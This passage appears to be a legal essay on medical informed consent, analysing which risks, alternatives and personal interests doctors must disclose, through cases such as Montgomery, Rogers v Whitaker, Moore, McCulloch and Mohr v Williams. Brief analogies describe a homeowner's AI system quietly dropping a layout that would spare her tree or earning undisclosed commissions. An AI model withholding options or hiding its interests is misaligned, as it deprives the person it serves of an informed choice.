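Mrs Duce's claim failed before the judges reached materiality, so the list did not decide the case. She had a hysterectomy that left her with permanent nerve pain, and nobody had warned her that this could happen. The barrister Cashman (2018) explains in *Consent, causation and Chester* that the claim failed at this earlier stage because gynaecologists in 2008 did not generally know of the risk. The trial judge also found that she would have had the operation even if she had been warned.

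The court did not assign weights to the factors. According to Rix's *Expert evidence and the materiality of a risk* (2025), English courts now divide the evidence much as Robinson did, and do not let medical experts alone determine whether a risk was material.

### Montgomery: a risk of 9 to 10%

Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had insulin-dependent diabetes, which tends to make babies large, especially around the shoulders. Both sides in the later lawsuit agreed that diabetic mothers face a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head emerges but the shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Montgomery said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, told her that she could deliver vaginally and that the doctors would turn to a caesarean if labour went badly,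 but did not tell her about the risk of shoulder dystocia. McLellan thought grave harm to the baby very unlikely and testified that if she mentioned the danger, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she considered contrary to mothers' interests.

McLellan would have offered a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kg. She estimated that it would weigh 3.9 kg at 38 weeks of pregnancy, but she had arranged to induce labour five days later. She accepted at trial that an estimate for the later date would have exceeded 4 kg. She had also ignored the scan's 10% margin of error, because allowing for it would have meant operating on virtually all diabetic women. Her seemingly technical choice of date determined whether the patient heard about the option of a caesarean.

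The baby weighed 4.25 kg, and his shoulders got stuck. In the twelve minutes between his head appearing and his delivery, pressure on the umbilical cord cut off some or all of his oxygen. He has cerebral palsy affecting all four limbs, and the delivery also paralysed one arm.

The Scottish courts had concentrated on the very small risk of grave injury to the baby. When shoulder dystocia occurs with a diabetic mother, the chance of nerve damage in the baby's arm is about 0.2%, and the chance that a trapped cord will cause brain damage or death is below 0.1%. If both figures are shares of dystocia cases, as the wording of the judgment suggests, the chances before labour began were about a tenth as high, or roughly 1 in 5,000 for nerve damage and less than 1 in 10,000 for brain damage or death.

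Kerr and Reed held that McLellan should have told Montgomery about the dystocia itself, because it is an emergency for the mother too. Staff may force her knees up towards her shoulders. If that fails, doctors may try to push the baby's head back inside her for an emergency caesarean, or cut through the joint at the front of her pelvis. About 11% of mothers bleed heavily after a dystocia and 3.8% suffer the most severe kind of tear. A planned caesarean carried an extremely small risk for the mother and almost none for the baby. McLellan's reason for keeping quiet also counted against her. She expected the information to change her patients' decisions, which is very good evidence that it was material.

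The chance of harm therefore depended on which harm was counted. It was nearly 10% for a difficult and frightening birth, and a tiny fraction of that for brain damage. Reid (2015), in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board and the Rights of the Reasonable Patient*, points out that the baby's injuries came from a small risk within a larger one, and that the small risk might not have required a warning by itself. The Supreme Court still seems right to treat the dystocia itself as the risk, because Montgomery had to choose between two ways of giving birth, and one of them carried that risk.

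### Rogers v. Whitaker: a risk of 1 in 14,000

Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at the age of nine. In 1984, when she was preparing to return to paid work, the eye surgeon Christopher Rogers told her that an operation on that eye would improve its appearance and probably restore significant sight. The operation did not help, and it set off sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation that spreads to the other eye. She lost all sight in her left eye.

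According to the evidence, the chance of this inflammation was about 1 in 14,000 operations, or slightly higher when, as here, the eye had an old penetrating injury. The chance of blindness was lower still, because the inflammation does not always destroy sight. Other complications, including a detached retina, were more common. But *Rogers v. Whitaker* (Mason, Brennan and colleagues, 1992) notes that the inflammation was the only complication that could leave her blind in both eyes. Rogers accepted that, apart from death under the anaesthetic, it was the worst possible outcome for her.

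The trial judge found that Whitaker had "incessantly" questioned her surgeon about possible complications. The day before surgery she asked whether someone could cover her good eye to protect it, and the hospital's notes recorded her fear that the surgeon would operate on the wrong one. She never asked whether surgery on the right eye could harm the left. Some doctors testified that they would have mentioned the inflammation only if she had asked that exact question. The High Court of Australia found this view "curious" and upheld her award of more than A$800,000.

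### Why no percentage fits

| Patient | Undisclosed risk | Chance | Purpose of the treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry Canterbury | Paralysis | About 1% | Relief of back pain | A jury should decide whether the risk was material |
| Nadine Montgomery | Shoulder dystocia | 9–10% | Vaginal delivery, with a caesarean available | The doctor should have disclosed it |
| Maree Whitaker | Inflammation that could blind her good eye | About 1 in 14,000 | Better appearance and perhaps some sight in a bad eye | The doctor should have disclosed it |

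A rule that doctors must disclose any risk of at least 1% would cover the risk of dystocia and just about cover the risk of paralysis in Canterbury. It would not cover Whitaker's risk of blindness, which was 140 times smaller than the threshold. If courts lowered the threshold to 1 in 14,000 to include it, every patient would hear a long list of complications, and the one Whitaker most needed to know about might be near the bottom.

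Separate thresholds for grave and minor harms would work better. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, already takes a similar approach. Kerr and Reed cite its advice that doctors should tell patients about any serious adverse outcome, even a very unlikely one, and about less serious complications if they are frequent. That advice would have covered all three patients, but it does not specify how unlikely an outcome can be before a doctor may leave it out. Nor would any table of harms show that the left eye mattered more to Whitaker than it would to someone who could see with both.

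Judges have also reached different conclusions about similar odds. In *Sidaway*, Lord Scarman could not find that a risk of less than 1% to the patient's spinal cord was material, while Robinson thought a jury might reasonably find that a 1% risk of paralysis was. When a judge offers a number as an illustration, later judges may treat it as a limit. Kerr and Reed complained that some judges had concentrated on Lord Bridge's wording and his example of a 10% risk of stroke, and had lost sight of the underlying principle that a patient needs certain information to make a choice.

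Reid expects the mathematical probability of a risk to remain a baseline. This is sensible, since doctors need somewhere to start, so long as they don't dismiss a risk as immaterial only because its probability is low.

### The particular patient

The Australian judges added a rule to the reasonable-person test. A risk is also material if the doctor knows, or reasonably should know, that this particular patient would likely consider it significant. Kerr and Reed adopted this particular-patient test for Britain.

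Robinson's definition already covers some of this, because it puts the reasonable person in the patient's position, and having only one good eye is part of that position. Mason and colleagues thought it arguable that any reasonable person in Whitaker's position would want a warning before an operation she did not need. They relied on her own concern partly because the trial judge was not satisfied that proper practice required a warning for a patient who expressed no desire for information, and she had not challenged this finding on appeal.

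The additional rule matters most when a patient cares about something that a reasonable person in the same circumstances might not. Most homeowners might give up an old pear tree for a downstairs bathroom. An owner who has mentioned that her late husband planted the tree probably would not, and whoever plans the bathroom's drain should realize that the tree may matter to her. The rule is narrower than the one in *Scott*, because a doctor is not responsible for a concern that nobody could have been expected to discover.

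Patients don't have to phrase their concerns as precise questions. The trial judge in *Montgomery* had ruled that Mrs Montgomery's worries about her baby's size created no duty to explain the risks, because she had not asked about specific ones. Kerr and Reed considered expressions of concern plainly relevant. They also quoted an Australian judge's warning that courts should not be too quick to discard the particular-patient test merely because a patient did not ask certain kinds of questions.

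Doctors therefore have to talk to patients to learn what might matter to them. Kerr and Reed describe the doctor's advisory role as a dialogue, which should leave the patient understanding how serious her condition is, the possible benefits and risks of the treatment, and the reasonable alternatives. A doctor does not satisfy this duty by bombarding her with technical detail or by getting her to sign a form. Scott, for example, had signed a routine consent form before her hysterectomy. Dialogue also weakens Robinson's objection to a subjective test. He feared that doctors would have to guess what their patients cared about, but a dialogue lets doctors ask them.

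Asking takes time, and the judges were not very convincing about where doctors would find it. They said that professional guidance had long required much the same, that hurried doctors need a legal obligation to make them pause, and that health services in countries with a similar rule had "presumably adjusted", though they cited no evidence of this. They also compared the likely complaints of healthcare providers to those of drinks manufacturers after the courts made them liable for contaminated bottles. Reid objects that a manufacturer can raise prices to pay for cleaner bottles, while a health board cannot easily find extra money for longer consultations. She also suggests that patients may sue over the quality of the dialogue itself, and that doctors may perform many needless caesareans if every risk of natural birth becomes material.

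Reid also asks how much of a patient's background belongs to her "position". The Supreme Court mentioned that Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology and that her mother and sister were doctors, and Reid asks whether doctors now owe less information to patients with no scientific training. Doctors should not tell these patients less, because a woman without a degree has just as much reason to care about her baby getting stuck in her pelvis. Her education may affect how a doctor explains the danger, but the doctor should still disclose it.

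### Facts about the doctor

Some facts that would affect a patient's decision are about the doctor. John Moore went to the UCLA Medical Center in 1976 with hairy-cell leukaemia, and Dr. David Golde recommended removing his spleen. According to Moore, Golde had arranged before the operation to keep parts of the spleen for research and did not tell him. Over the next seven years, Moore travelled from Seattle several times so that Golde could take blood, bone marrow and other samples. Golde meanwhile developed a cell line from Moore's blood cells, which the university patented. A biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years.

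The Supreme Court of California had to assume that these allegations were true, because it was deciding only whether Moore could sue. Justice Panelli (1990), in *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*, rejected Moore's claim that the defendants had wrongfully taken his property, but let his claim about consent proceed. He held that a doctor must disclose any personal interest unrelated to the patient's health, whether financial or scientific, that may affect medical judgment. A doctor with such an interest may be tempted to order a procedure that is useful to science but does little or nothing for the patient.

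Golde argued that research on cells already removed could not affect Moore's medical interests. Panelli agreed, provided that the doctor had no research plans when recommending the procedure. If the plans came first, they might have influenced the recommendation, even unconsciously. Panelli acknowledged that hearing about a doctor's finances might distract patients from their health, but thought patients should decide where their interests lay.

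Moore may have needed to have his spleen removed. Although Golde's interest did not make the surgery more dangerous, it gave Moore a reason to seek a second opinion. The homeowner would have a similar reason if the company behind her AI system earned a commission on walk-in showers.

A doctor's inexperience is different because it can change the risk itself. Donna Johnson had an aneurysm, a weak bulge in a brain artery, and Dr. Richard Kokemoor proposed to operate. According to the malpractice insurer OMIC, he warned her of death, stroke and blindness but put the risk at about 2%. He had operated on this type of aneurysm only twice. The surgery left her partly paralysed in all four limbs. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals (1994) summarised evidence that the chance of a bad outcome was about 10% with a master surgeon, 15% on average, and 20 to 30% with Kokemoor.

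That court held that the trial judge should not have let the jury hear that Kokemoor ought to have referred Johnson to a more experienced surgeon. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin disagreed, mainly because the patient standard itself made such evidence relevant. In *Johnson Ex Rel. Adler v. Kokemoor*, Justice Abrahamson (1996) reversed the decision and sent the case back only to settle the damages. An annotation to the state's consent statute, published by Justia, states the resulting rule that a court may admit statistics on doctors' success rates with a procedure if the rates differ substantially and a reasonable person would consider the difference material.

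Other courts have refused to go this far. In *Duttry v. Patterson* (2001), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a surgeon's experience was irrelevant to informed consent, even when the patient had asked about it. One reason for caution is that a duty to disclose facts about the surgeon has no obvious limit. A patient might also care about a surgeon's exam results, debts, divorce or hours of sleep. New surgeons also need to operate on patients to gain experience, and a surgeon who has performed an operation twice has no meaningful success rate. OMIC describes the 20 to 30% figure as an estimate for surgeons with limited experience, including Kokemoor.

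These are good reasons to limit the duty, but they do not justify what Kokemoor told Johnson. The experts put her chance of a bad outcome at least ten times higher than his figure, and she could have reduced it by choosing another surgeon. If doctors must disclose a 1% risk because it might change a patient's mind, it is hard to see why they may omit a difference of 10 percentage points because it depends on the surgeon.

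## Which treatment options the doctor may leave out

The patient standard governs whether a doctor must mention a known risk. But British courts use the professional standard to judge how well doctors identify the risks and decide which treatments are worth considering. A doctor may therefore have to explain four treatments in detail and be free not to mention six others.

### Which risks a doctor should know about

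In *Duce*, a case about permanent nerve pain after a hysterectomy, the English Court of Appeal separated the questions doctors should answer from those judges should answer. Mrs Duce had suffered painful, heavy periods for years. According to the barristers Kriti Upadhyay and Sophie Holme in *Informed Consent: Who knows what's best?* (2026), her doctors tried to steer her towards other treatments, but she insisted on surgery. In March 2008 surgeons removed her womb, ovaries and fallopian tubes. Staff had told her that the operation might not relieve her existing pain and that she might have three to six months of numbness or pain afterwards, but they did not mention that the new pain might be permanent.

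Lord Justice Hamblen set out a two-stage test. A court first asks which risks the doctor knew or should have known about, which is a matter for medical expertise. It then asks whether those risks were material, and the judge decides this by the patient standard and may disagree with the experts. Mrs Duce lost at the first stage, so it made no difference how much a lifetime of pain would have mattered to her. That seems fair, since her doctors could not have disclosed a danger their profession had not yet recognised. The test does not excuse a doctor who has failed to learn what colleagues know.

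*Duce* was about risks, but *Montgomery* also required doctors to tell patients about any "reasonable" alternative treatment. The *Montgomery* judges did not explain who decides what is reasonable, and that question reached the UK Supreme Court in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board*.

### The drug that Neil McCulloch was not offered

Neil McCulloch, aged 39, arrived at a Scottish hospital on 23 March 2012 with severe chest pains, nausea and vomiting. Tests suggested pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, and showed fluid in the sac. Within hours he was on a ventilator. He recovered enough to go home on 30 March, but returned by ambulance two days later with more chest pain.

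Dr Labinjoh, a consultant cardiologist, was not in charge of his care. On 3 April colleagues asked her to help interpret an ultrasound scan of his heart. She saw no convincing sign that the fluid was compressing it, and went to the ward to check that he looked as well as the scan suggested. He had just taken a shower, was moving around, and told her that he had no chest pain. Labinjoh was not sure that he had pericarditis. She did not prescribe ibuprofen or any other non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), or discuss one with him, though she would probably have prescribed one if he had been in pain.

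The hospital discharged him on 6 April. His wife thought he was very unwell, and he had to lean on her to walk. His heart stopped at home the next day, and he died in the emergency room because the fluid had compressed his heart. His family sued the health board, arguing that Labinjoh should have told him about NSAIDs, that he would have taken one, and that it would have saved him.

The medical experts agreed that doctors normally prescribe NSAIDs for pericarditis, but disagreed about patients who are not in pain. Dr Flapan, for the family, would usually prescribe one anyway, because he expected that less inflammation would mean less fluid. Dr Bloomfield, for the health board, saw no clear benefit without pain, and thought McCulloch's history of stomach trouble was a reason not to prescribe one. Textbooks and European guidelines supported the use of NSAIDs for pericarditis, but no clinical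 trial had shown that they change how the fluid develops. The trial judge found that neither expert's view was unreasonable or illogical.

That finding was enough to defeat the family's claim if the professional standard applied, and all five Supreme Court judges held that it did. In their joint judgment, Hamblen and Burrows took "reasonable alternative" to mean a clinically appropriate one. Labinjoh did not consider an NSAID appropriate for a patient with no pain and no clear diagnosis, and a responsible body of doctors agreed with her, so she had no duty to mention it. The judges did not consider whether the drug would have saved McCulloch. The Scottish appeal court had seen no way the family could have proved that it would.

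### Ten possible treatments, four disclosed

Hamblen and Burrows illustrated the rule with an invented case. After diagnosing a patient, a doctor has ten treatments to consider, each of which some responsible body of doctors would regard as possible. The doctor judges that only four are reasonable for this patient, and a responsible body of doctors supports that judgment. The doctor must then tell the patient about those four, including the advantages, disadvantages and material risks of each, and about having no treatment if that is also reasonable. The doctor need not mention the other six.

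The doctor cannot mention only a personal favourite among the four reasonable treatments. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, suggested that doctors could tell an uninterested patient about fewer of them. The judges rejected this because doctors would then have to decide which reasonable treatments it was reasonable to mention. Unless the patient asks for more or less information, the doctor must describe every reasonable option.

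The judges also declined to require doctors to mention a further treatment that they know other responsible doctors would offer. As a result, two patients with the same illness can be told about different treatments. Dr Flapan would have told McCulloch about NSAIDs, while Dr Bloomfield could lawfully have left them out. In the invented case, another doctor with equally good professional support might choose a different four of the ten treatments, and neither doctor would have to tell the patient that the other list existed.

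### The court's reasons

The judges' main legal argument was that they were only applying *Montgomery*. That decision distinguished considering treatments, which depends on a doctor's professional skill, from discussing them with the patient. They said that deciding which treatments are reasonable is part of considering them, just as *Duce* had left it to doctors to identify risks. They added that nobody in *Montgomery* had disputed that a caesarean was a reasonable alternative, so their rule would not have changed the result. Lord Reed, who had co-written *Montgomery*, agreed with them.

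But *Montgomery* can also support the family. In the same passage, the judges wrote that doctors' expertise does not mean doctors alone should decide whether to discuss "the availability of an alternative form of treatment". Hamblen and Burrows could answer that a treatment becomes an alternative for discussion only once the doctor has found it appropriate, but that is not the only possible reading. Tan (2024), in *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments*, points out that Singapore's Court of Appeal read *Montgomery* differently in *Hii Chii Kok*, before Singapore's Parliament changed the law. On the court's reading, doctors had to mention the alternatives that a reasonable patient, or the particular patient, would want to know about. The *McCulloch* judgment does not discuss the Singapore case.

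The judges also relied on the argument, made by both the BMA and the General Medical Council, that doctors need clinical judgment to work out which treatments are reasonable. That is true, but it does not show that clinical judgment is enough. Doctors also need expertise to estimate risks, yet the courts let patients decide which risks to run.

The judges also reasoned that a wider duty would put doctors in the awkward position of presenting treatments they considered unsuitable. They took an example from Lord Boyd's decision in *AH v Greater Glasgow Health Board* (2018). A common treatment may be dangerous for a patient who takes drugs for another condition, and it seems odd to make the doctor offer it. The example is convincing but easy, since nearly every patient would reject the treatment on learning of the danger. It does not deal with treatments that responsible doctors disagree about.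 Doctors can also mention a treatment and advise against it, as Labinjoh did with McCulloch, who already knew that doctors could drain the fluid with a needle. She did not consider this a reasonable option, but she discussed it with him and explained that he did not need it.

The judges also worried about overloading patients. They accepted the BMA's point that too much information can be as unhelpful as too little, and doubted that doctors would filter the options under the family's rule. Ten treatments with all their risks would be a lot to take in, but McCulloch's family complained about the omission of one familiar type of drug.

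The judges' most practical reason was that the family's rule would create uncertainty. A court would consider which treatments a reasonable patient would find significant or might agree to, which ones this particular patient would, and which ones the doctor should realise the profession considers reasonable. The judges thought this too complicated for doctors to apply during a consultation. They also feared that doctors would protect themselves by listing every treatment, because they could not predict how a court would judge the matter in hindsight. This is a serious objection, although doctors already face much the same uncertainty when they decide which risks are material.

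### Values inside a clinical judgment

McCulloch's family accepted that the professional standard determines which alternatives a doctor should know about. But they argued that whether a known alternative is reasonable depends on the patient's circumstances, aims and values. They wanted treatments to be handled in the same two stages as risks are in *Duce*, so that doctors would identify the possible treatments and the court would then decide which of them the patient should have heard about. Hamblen and Burrows called this argument "beguiling but flawed", because they thought doctors need professional skill to identify reasonable treatments as well as possible ones.

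To call a treatment unreasonable, a doctor has to estimate what it will do and then decide whether the benefits are worth the harms. Suppose an operation controls a disease in 95 patients out of 100 and a drug controls it in 85, but the operation may damage the nerves of the voice box. A doctor who cares most about controlling the disease might rule the drug out, while a singer might well choose it to protect her voice. Knowing more about both treatments doesn't make the doctor a better judge of how much her voice matters to her.

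The duty to disclose material risks would only partly protect the singer. She would hear about the danger to her voice and could refuse the operation. But if the doctor had left out the drug, she would think that refusing meant having no treatment, so she might accept the operation. The homeowner could lose her pear tree in the same way. If her AI system considered ten layouts for the bathroom and showed her the four it thought sensible, it might have discarded the layout that spared the tree, because that one cost £2,000 more.

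McCulloch's own case is harder. Whether NSAIDs reduce fluid around the heart is a medical question, but it is partly up to the patient to decide if an unproven chance of reducing it is worth an upset stomach. A man who had been on a ventilator ten days earlier might have gladly taken that chance. However, the Scottish appeal court thought the medical literature did not seem to support any benefit beyond pain relief, and if there was no benefit, he had nothing to weigh against the side effects.

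The family's rule would also have been hard to limit. A patient's values cannot make a useless treatment work, so courts would have had to separate treatments doctors reject on medical facts from those they reject because of how they weigh the results. Doctors often have both kinds of reason, as Dr Bloomfield did.

A narrower rule would have avoided much of this difficulty. Doctors would have to mention a treatment if they actually knew that a responsible body of colleagues would offer it to such a patient, but they could explain why they advised against it. Professional opinion would limit the list, and doctors would not need to guess what a court might later think reasonable. The judges considered a version of this rule, which might also have covered what doctors ought to know. They rejected it in a few lines because it would complicate the law and create the conflict in the doctor's role.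 This is the least convincing part of the judgment, since a doctor who says "some of my colleagues would offer you this, and I would not" is giving honest advice.

Academic opinion is divided. Stanley and Forsberg (2024), in *Disappointingly clinical*, argue that *McCulloch* is inconsistent with *Montgomery* and artificially splits up the duty to disclose, though they think the two decisions could be reconciled in a way that leaves room for patients to evaluate their own interests. Hobson, in *Still No(,) More Bolam Please*, considers the judgment "overly deferential" to doctors. Jaffer and Reed-Berendt, whom Tan cites, had wanted a single test for risks and alternatives, based on what the patient would want to know. *Duty to disclose*, an opinion piece in Scottish Legal News, criticises the judges for barely analysing the principles behind the family's case. The criticism is fair, because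 when the family's lawyer argued that letting experts filter the options would undermine the patient's right to choose, the judges mostly replied that they were applying *Montgomery* and that the family wanted to extend it.

Tan finds the decision defensible but regrets that it cites no academic writing, particularly since Lord Burrows had said in a lecture how useful such writing is to judges. Tan also quotes Amirthalingam, a supporter of the professional standard, who argues that respecting patients' autonomy does not mean giving them a free choice of treatment. Guildhall Chambers' *Back to the drawing board for patient autonomy* (2023) says that *McCulloch* clarified *Montgomery* rather than weakening it, because *Montgomery* had already mentioned risks and alternatives separately.

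The website Mental Capacity Law and Policy offers a more sympathetic reading of the case, suggesting that the judges saw medical autonomy as a joint exercise between a doctor who is expert in the medicine and a patient who is expert in themselves. This works only if the patient can contribute before the doctor has settled on a list of treatments. Hamblen and Burrows partly allowed for this by accepting that talking with a patient may add treatments to the list of reasonable ones or remove some. A doctor who learned that the patient was a singer might therefore put the drug back on the list. But if the doctor still left it off, the patient would have to show that no responsible body of doctors would have done the same.

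### When professional support is not enough

Under *Bolitho*, a judge may still reject medical opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that when doctors defend a practice by its risks and benefits, their opinion is reasonable only if they have weighed one against the other. He expected judges to reject expert opinion rarely, and warned them not to use the rule to choose between two views that both have logical support.

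Mr Justice Green gave more detailed guidance on assessing expert opinion in *C v North Cumbria University Hospitals Trust* (2014). Judges should consider whether an expert is competent and testifying in good faith, but above all whether the opinion is logical. An expert should have addressed everything relevant at the time of the treatment, and should reconsider an opinion if the evidence at trial undermines its assumptions.

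Both experts in *McCulloch* passed this test. It protects patients from experts who have overlooked something, but much less from those who have considered everything and weigh the results differently than the patient would. A surgeon who thinks a ten-point advantage in disease control is worth the risk to a singer's voice has not made a logical mistake.

### How later courts have applied the rule

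The Court of Appeal reached a similar position in *Bilal v St George's University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2023), a month before the Supreme Court decided *McCulloch*. Hyam (2023) notes in *Reasonable Alternative Treatments* that *Bilal* was decided after the hearing in *McCulloch*. The Supreme Court did not mention *Bilal*, though Guildhall Chambers considers the two decisions consistent.

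Patients have still won cases under the rule. In *Winterbotham v Shahrak* (2024), a woman had suffered for years from a partly erupted wisdom tooth and went to a private dentist because the NHS wait was so long. He removed the tooth competently, but the operation damaged the nerve that serves the tongue. According to Leitch's *Extracting Informed Consent*, she could have had a coronectomy, in which a dentist removes the crown of the tooth and leaves the root. A coronectomy did not carry the risk of nerve damage, although it might have required a second procedure.

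Both experts agreed that a coronectomy was a reasonable alternative, so the professional standard did not protect the dentist. He did not perform coronectomies, but the judge held that he should have told the patient about them because she could have gone elsewhere for one. The options a professional must disclose are therefore not limited to those he performs himself. The judge also found that she would have chosen a coronectomy. Tan notes that courts have not yet settled whether doctors must mention treatments that the NHS does not fund but that patients might obtain privately or abroad. The reasoning in *Winterbotham* points towards disclosure, although that patient was already paying for her treatment.

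A heart operation raised a more difficult question, about a variation in method rather than a different treatment. The patient, whom the court called HQA, was 25, had three young children, and had already had several heart operations. In May 2022 the surgeon Mohamed Nassar sawed through her breastbone and accidentally cut her aorta, which lay within 3 mm of the bone in places. It took 24 minutes to connect her fully to a heart-lung machine, and lack of oxygen damaged her brain. Nassar could have exposed the blood vessels in her groin before he began, so that his team could connect the machine faster in an emergency, but he had only marked their position on her skin.

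The hospital's expert, Mr Roberts, testified that responsible surgeons would support marking the vessels, but his report had not discussed how close the aorta was to the bone. In *HQA v Newcastle-upon-Tyne Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust*, the judge, Webb (2025), rated the risk of cutting the aorta as medium to high. Webb found no adequate evidence that responsible surgeons would accept only marking the vessels at that level of risk, or that the practice would satisfy *Bolitho*. Exposing the vessels would have saved about 13 minutes. Webb concluded that Nassar was negligent not to expose them, and so should have told HQA about that option. Webb did not consider the cut itself negligent.

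Webb then assumed that a responsible surgeon could have left the vessels unexposed. The experts on both sides regarded this as a technical detail and agreed that surgeons do not normally discuss how they would connect the machine unless a patient asks. Webb still thought that HQA should have known about the option of exposing the vessels, because it could reduce her chance of death or brain damage if a known danger occurred. The operation carried a 5–10% risk of death, and Webb held that a surgeon should not decide for a patient how much risk she is willing to run. Nassar first saw HQA that morning, and her text messages suggested that he spent at most about three minutes with her.

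This alternative finding may not fit *McCulloch*. Since *Montgomery*, a surgeon cannot justify silence about a material risk by showing that other surgeons are also silent, but surgeons' opinions about which methods are appropriate still count. Mr Roberts had described exposing the vessels as one of several strategies surgeons choose between case by case, which suggests that it was a reasonable option, but Nassar thought it inappropriate for HQA. If a responsible body of surgeons agreed with Nassar, *McCulloch* appears to let him leave it out. Webb did not address this problem, and later judges may give the finding little weight because it was not needed for the result.

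Webb's reasoning is still a better guide to what patients would want than a rule that leaves all technical steps to surgeons. The choice of thread in the Minnesota case was technical and made no difference the patient was likely to care about. Exposing the vessels was just as technical, but it might have affected whether HQA could go home to her children.

### What doctors are now told to do

Professional guidance sets a higher standard for doctors than *McCulloch* does in one respect. Under the BMA's *Consent and refusal by adults with decision-making capacity*, updated in March 2025, a doctor whose patient requests a clinically inappropriate treatment, in the doctor's view, should discuss the patient's reasons, including beliefs and other non-clinical factors. A doctor who still considers the treatment inappropriate need not provide it, but should explain why and mention the patient's other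 options, including a second opinion. The 2024 edition already stated that doctors may not present only the treatments they prefer, but need not mention one they consider unreasonable, even if they know that other doctors disagree.

Upadhyay and Holme praise the guidance but doubt that doctors will have time to follow it, especially a busy locum GP with five or ten minutes for each patient. They also point out that it does not rank the factors a doctor should consider. One doctor might prioritize the severity of the illness and another the patient's worry about a long recovery, so the two might present the same treatments very differently.

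The advice about inappropriate treatments also depends on the patient asking for one. A patient who has never heard of a drug gets neither an explanation of why it is unsuitable nor the suggestion of a second opinion, and has no reason to think that anything is missing.

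## When a doctor may act without asking

Doctors may sometimes treat a patient without permission, or with permission but without the usual explanation. The BMA (2024) recognises only two situations in which doctors can treat without permission: emergencies in which they cannot obtain it, and cases where the law prescribes otherwise, as with compulsory psychiatric treatment. Courts also excuse doctors from explaining risks when the explanation would harm the patient or the patient does not want it. They let doctors infer permission for routine steps and for treating some problems found during surgery. In *Canterbury*, the D.C. Circuit held that a doctor who claims an excuse for not explaining risks must produce the evidence for it, because usually only the doctor has that evidence.

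### Emergencies and routine steps

Under *Canterbury*, a doctor may treat without consent in an emergency if the patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to consent, harm from not treating is imminent, and that harm outweighs the harm threatened by the treatment. The doctor should still try to get a relative's consent if there is time. MDDUS's *Consent in adults* adds that the doctor must have been unable to find out what the patient wanted, and should choose the treatment that least restricts the patient's future choices. For example, if a temporary repair will keep a patient alive until she wakes, the doctor should prefer it to a permanent one that she might have refused.

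A danger that is months away does not count as an emergency. In *Tabor v. Scobee* (Kentucky Court of Appeals, 1952), a surgeon operating on 20-year-old Macine Tabor for appendicitis found that her Fallopian tubes were swollen, full of pus and sealed at both ends. He removed them because he feared they would burst, and said they would have had to come out within six months anyway. Other doctors approved and thought she was probably already sterile. But she was legally a minor, and her stepmother, who could have consented for her, was apparently in the hospital. The jury found for the surgeon, but the appeal judges ordered a new trial because the jury instructions would have excused him even if the danger lay in the future. He could still defend himself by showing that the tubes might have burst immediately, or that a second operation would have been unduly dangerous, so long as it was also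 impracticable to get consent from Tabor or her stepmother.

A doctor may take routine steps without asking even when there is no emergency, because the circumstances imply consent, though Pope limits this to steps that are unlikely to cause harm. Patients who hold out an arm can see the needle and can pull the arm back. It is therefore reasonable to infer consent when a patient is awake, but much less so when the patient is under anaesthetic.

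### Discoveries during an operation

In *Mohr v. Williams*, a patient consulted Williams, an ear specialist, about her right ear and agreed to an operation on it. Once she was unconscious, Williams examined her left ear thoroughly for the first time and found it worse than the right, with dead bone in the wall of the middle ear. Her family doctor, who was there at her request, looked and agreed with the diagnosis. Williams operated on the left ear instead.

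Although Williams's operation on Mohr was skilful and generally beneficial, the Minnesota Supreme Court (1905) held that it was at least a technical battery if she had not consented. Her family doctor's presence did not settle whether she had consented, since he had come to calm her nerves and nothing showed that she had authorised him to agree to a different operation. The court accepted that a surgeon may deal with an unexpected condition that would endanger the patient's life or health, but Williams had not come across the diseased ear while operating on the other one. The trial judge had found the jury's award of $14,322.50 excessive and ordered a new trial. The Supreme Court upheld that order and added that a jury should consider the benefit of the operation and the surgeon's good faith when setting damages.

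Seven years later, in *Bennan v. Parsonnet* (1912), Justice Garrison of New Jersey argued that anaesthesia had changed the problem, because surgeons now completed their diagnosis only when the patient could no longer answer questions about a new discovery. Somebody had to represent the patient during that time, and Garrison thought the law should treat the surgeon as the representative if the patient had appointed no one else. The surgeon in this case had repaired a rupture on the opposite side of the body from the one his patient had come about. Garrison considered this the same kind of operation with the same risks, and set aside the verdict for the patient.

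He also limited the surgeon's authority, which did not extend to an operation against the patient's will, a different sort of operation, or one with risks and results the patient had not contemplated. Within those limits the surgeon could use professional judgment, but no amount of skill would justify replacing the patient's will with the surgeon's own.

The Supreme Court of North Carolina went further in *Kennedy v. Parrott* (1956). During an appendectomy, Dr. Parrott found cysts on Phoebe Kennedy's ovaries and punctured them. She later developed an inflamed vein in her leg and sued. The court held that consent to major internal surgery is general unless proven otherwise. A surgeon may therefore treat any diseased condition in the area of the original incision when sound surgical practice requires it, if the patient cannot consent and nobody authorized to consent for her is immediately available.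 The court found it absurd to expect Parrott to leave her on the table while he looked for a relative, or to sew her up and operate again later.

Tabor and Kennedy each had an appendectomy and could not answer questions during it, but the difference in what their surgeons did helps reconcile the cases. Few patients would object to the puncture of a small cyst, while the removal of Tabor's tubes ended any hope she had of bearing children. The Kentucky judges suggested that this kind of difference matters when they considered the reverse case. If Tabor had come to have her tubes removed and the surgeon had also taken out an inflamed appendix, they would have been inclined to treat her consent as implied, because doctors generally considered the appendix useless and potentially dangerous.

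*Kennedy* has a weakness, though. The judges reasoned that patient and surgeon both know the diagnosis will be incomplete until the surgeon makes an incision. If they know that beforehand, the surgeon can describe the most likely discoveries and ask what to do about them while the patient is still awake. The excuse also depends on the patient being unconscious, whereas a builder who finds rot under a homeowner's floor can telephone her to ask.

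### Information that would harm the patient

In *Canterbury*, Spence kept silent partly because patients might react badly. The D.C. Circuit accepted that some do. A doctor may withhold information if hearing of a risk would leave the patient too ill or distraught to decide rationally, or if the distress would hinder the treatment or cause psychological damage. Lawyers call this the therapeutic exception, or therapeutic privilege.

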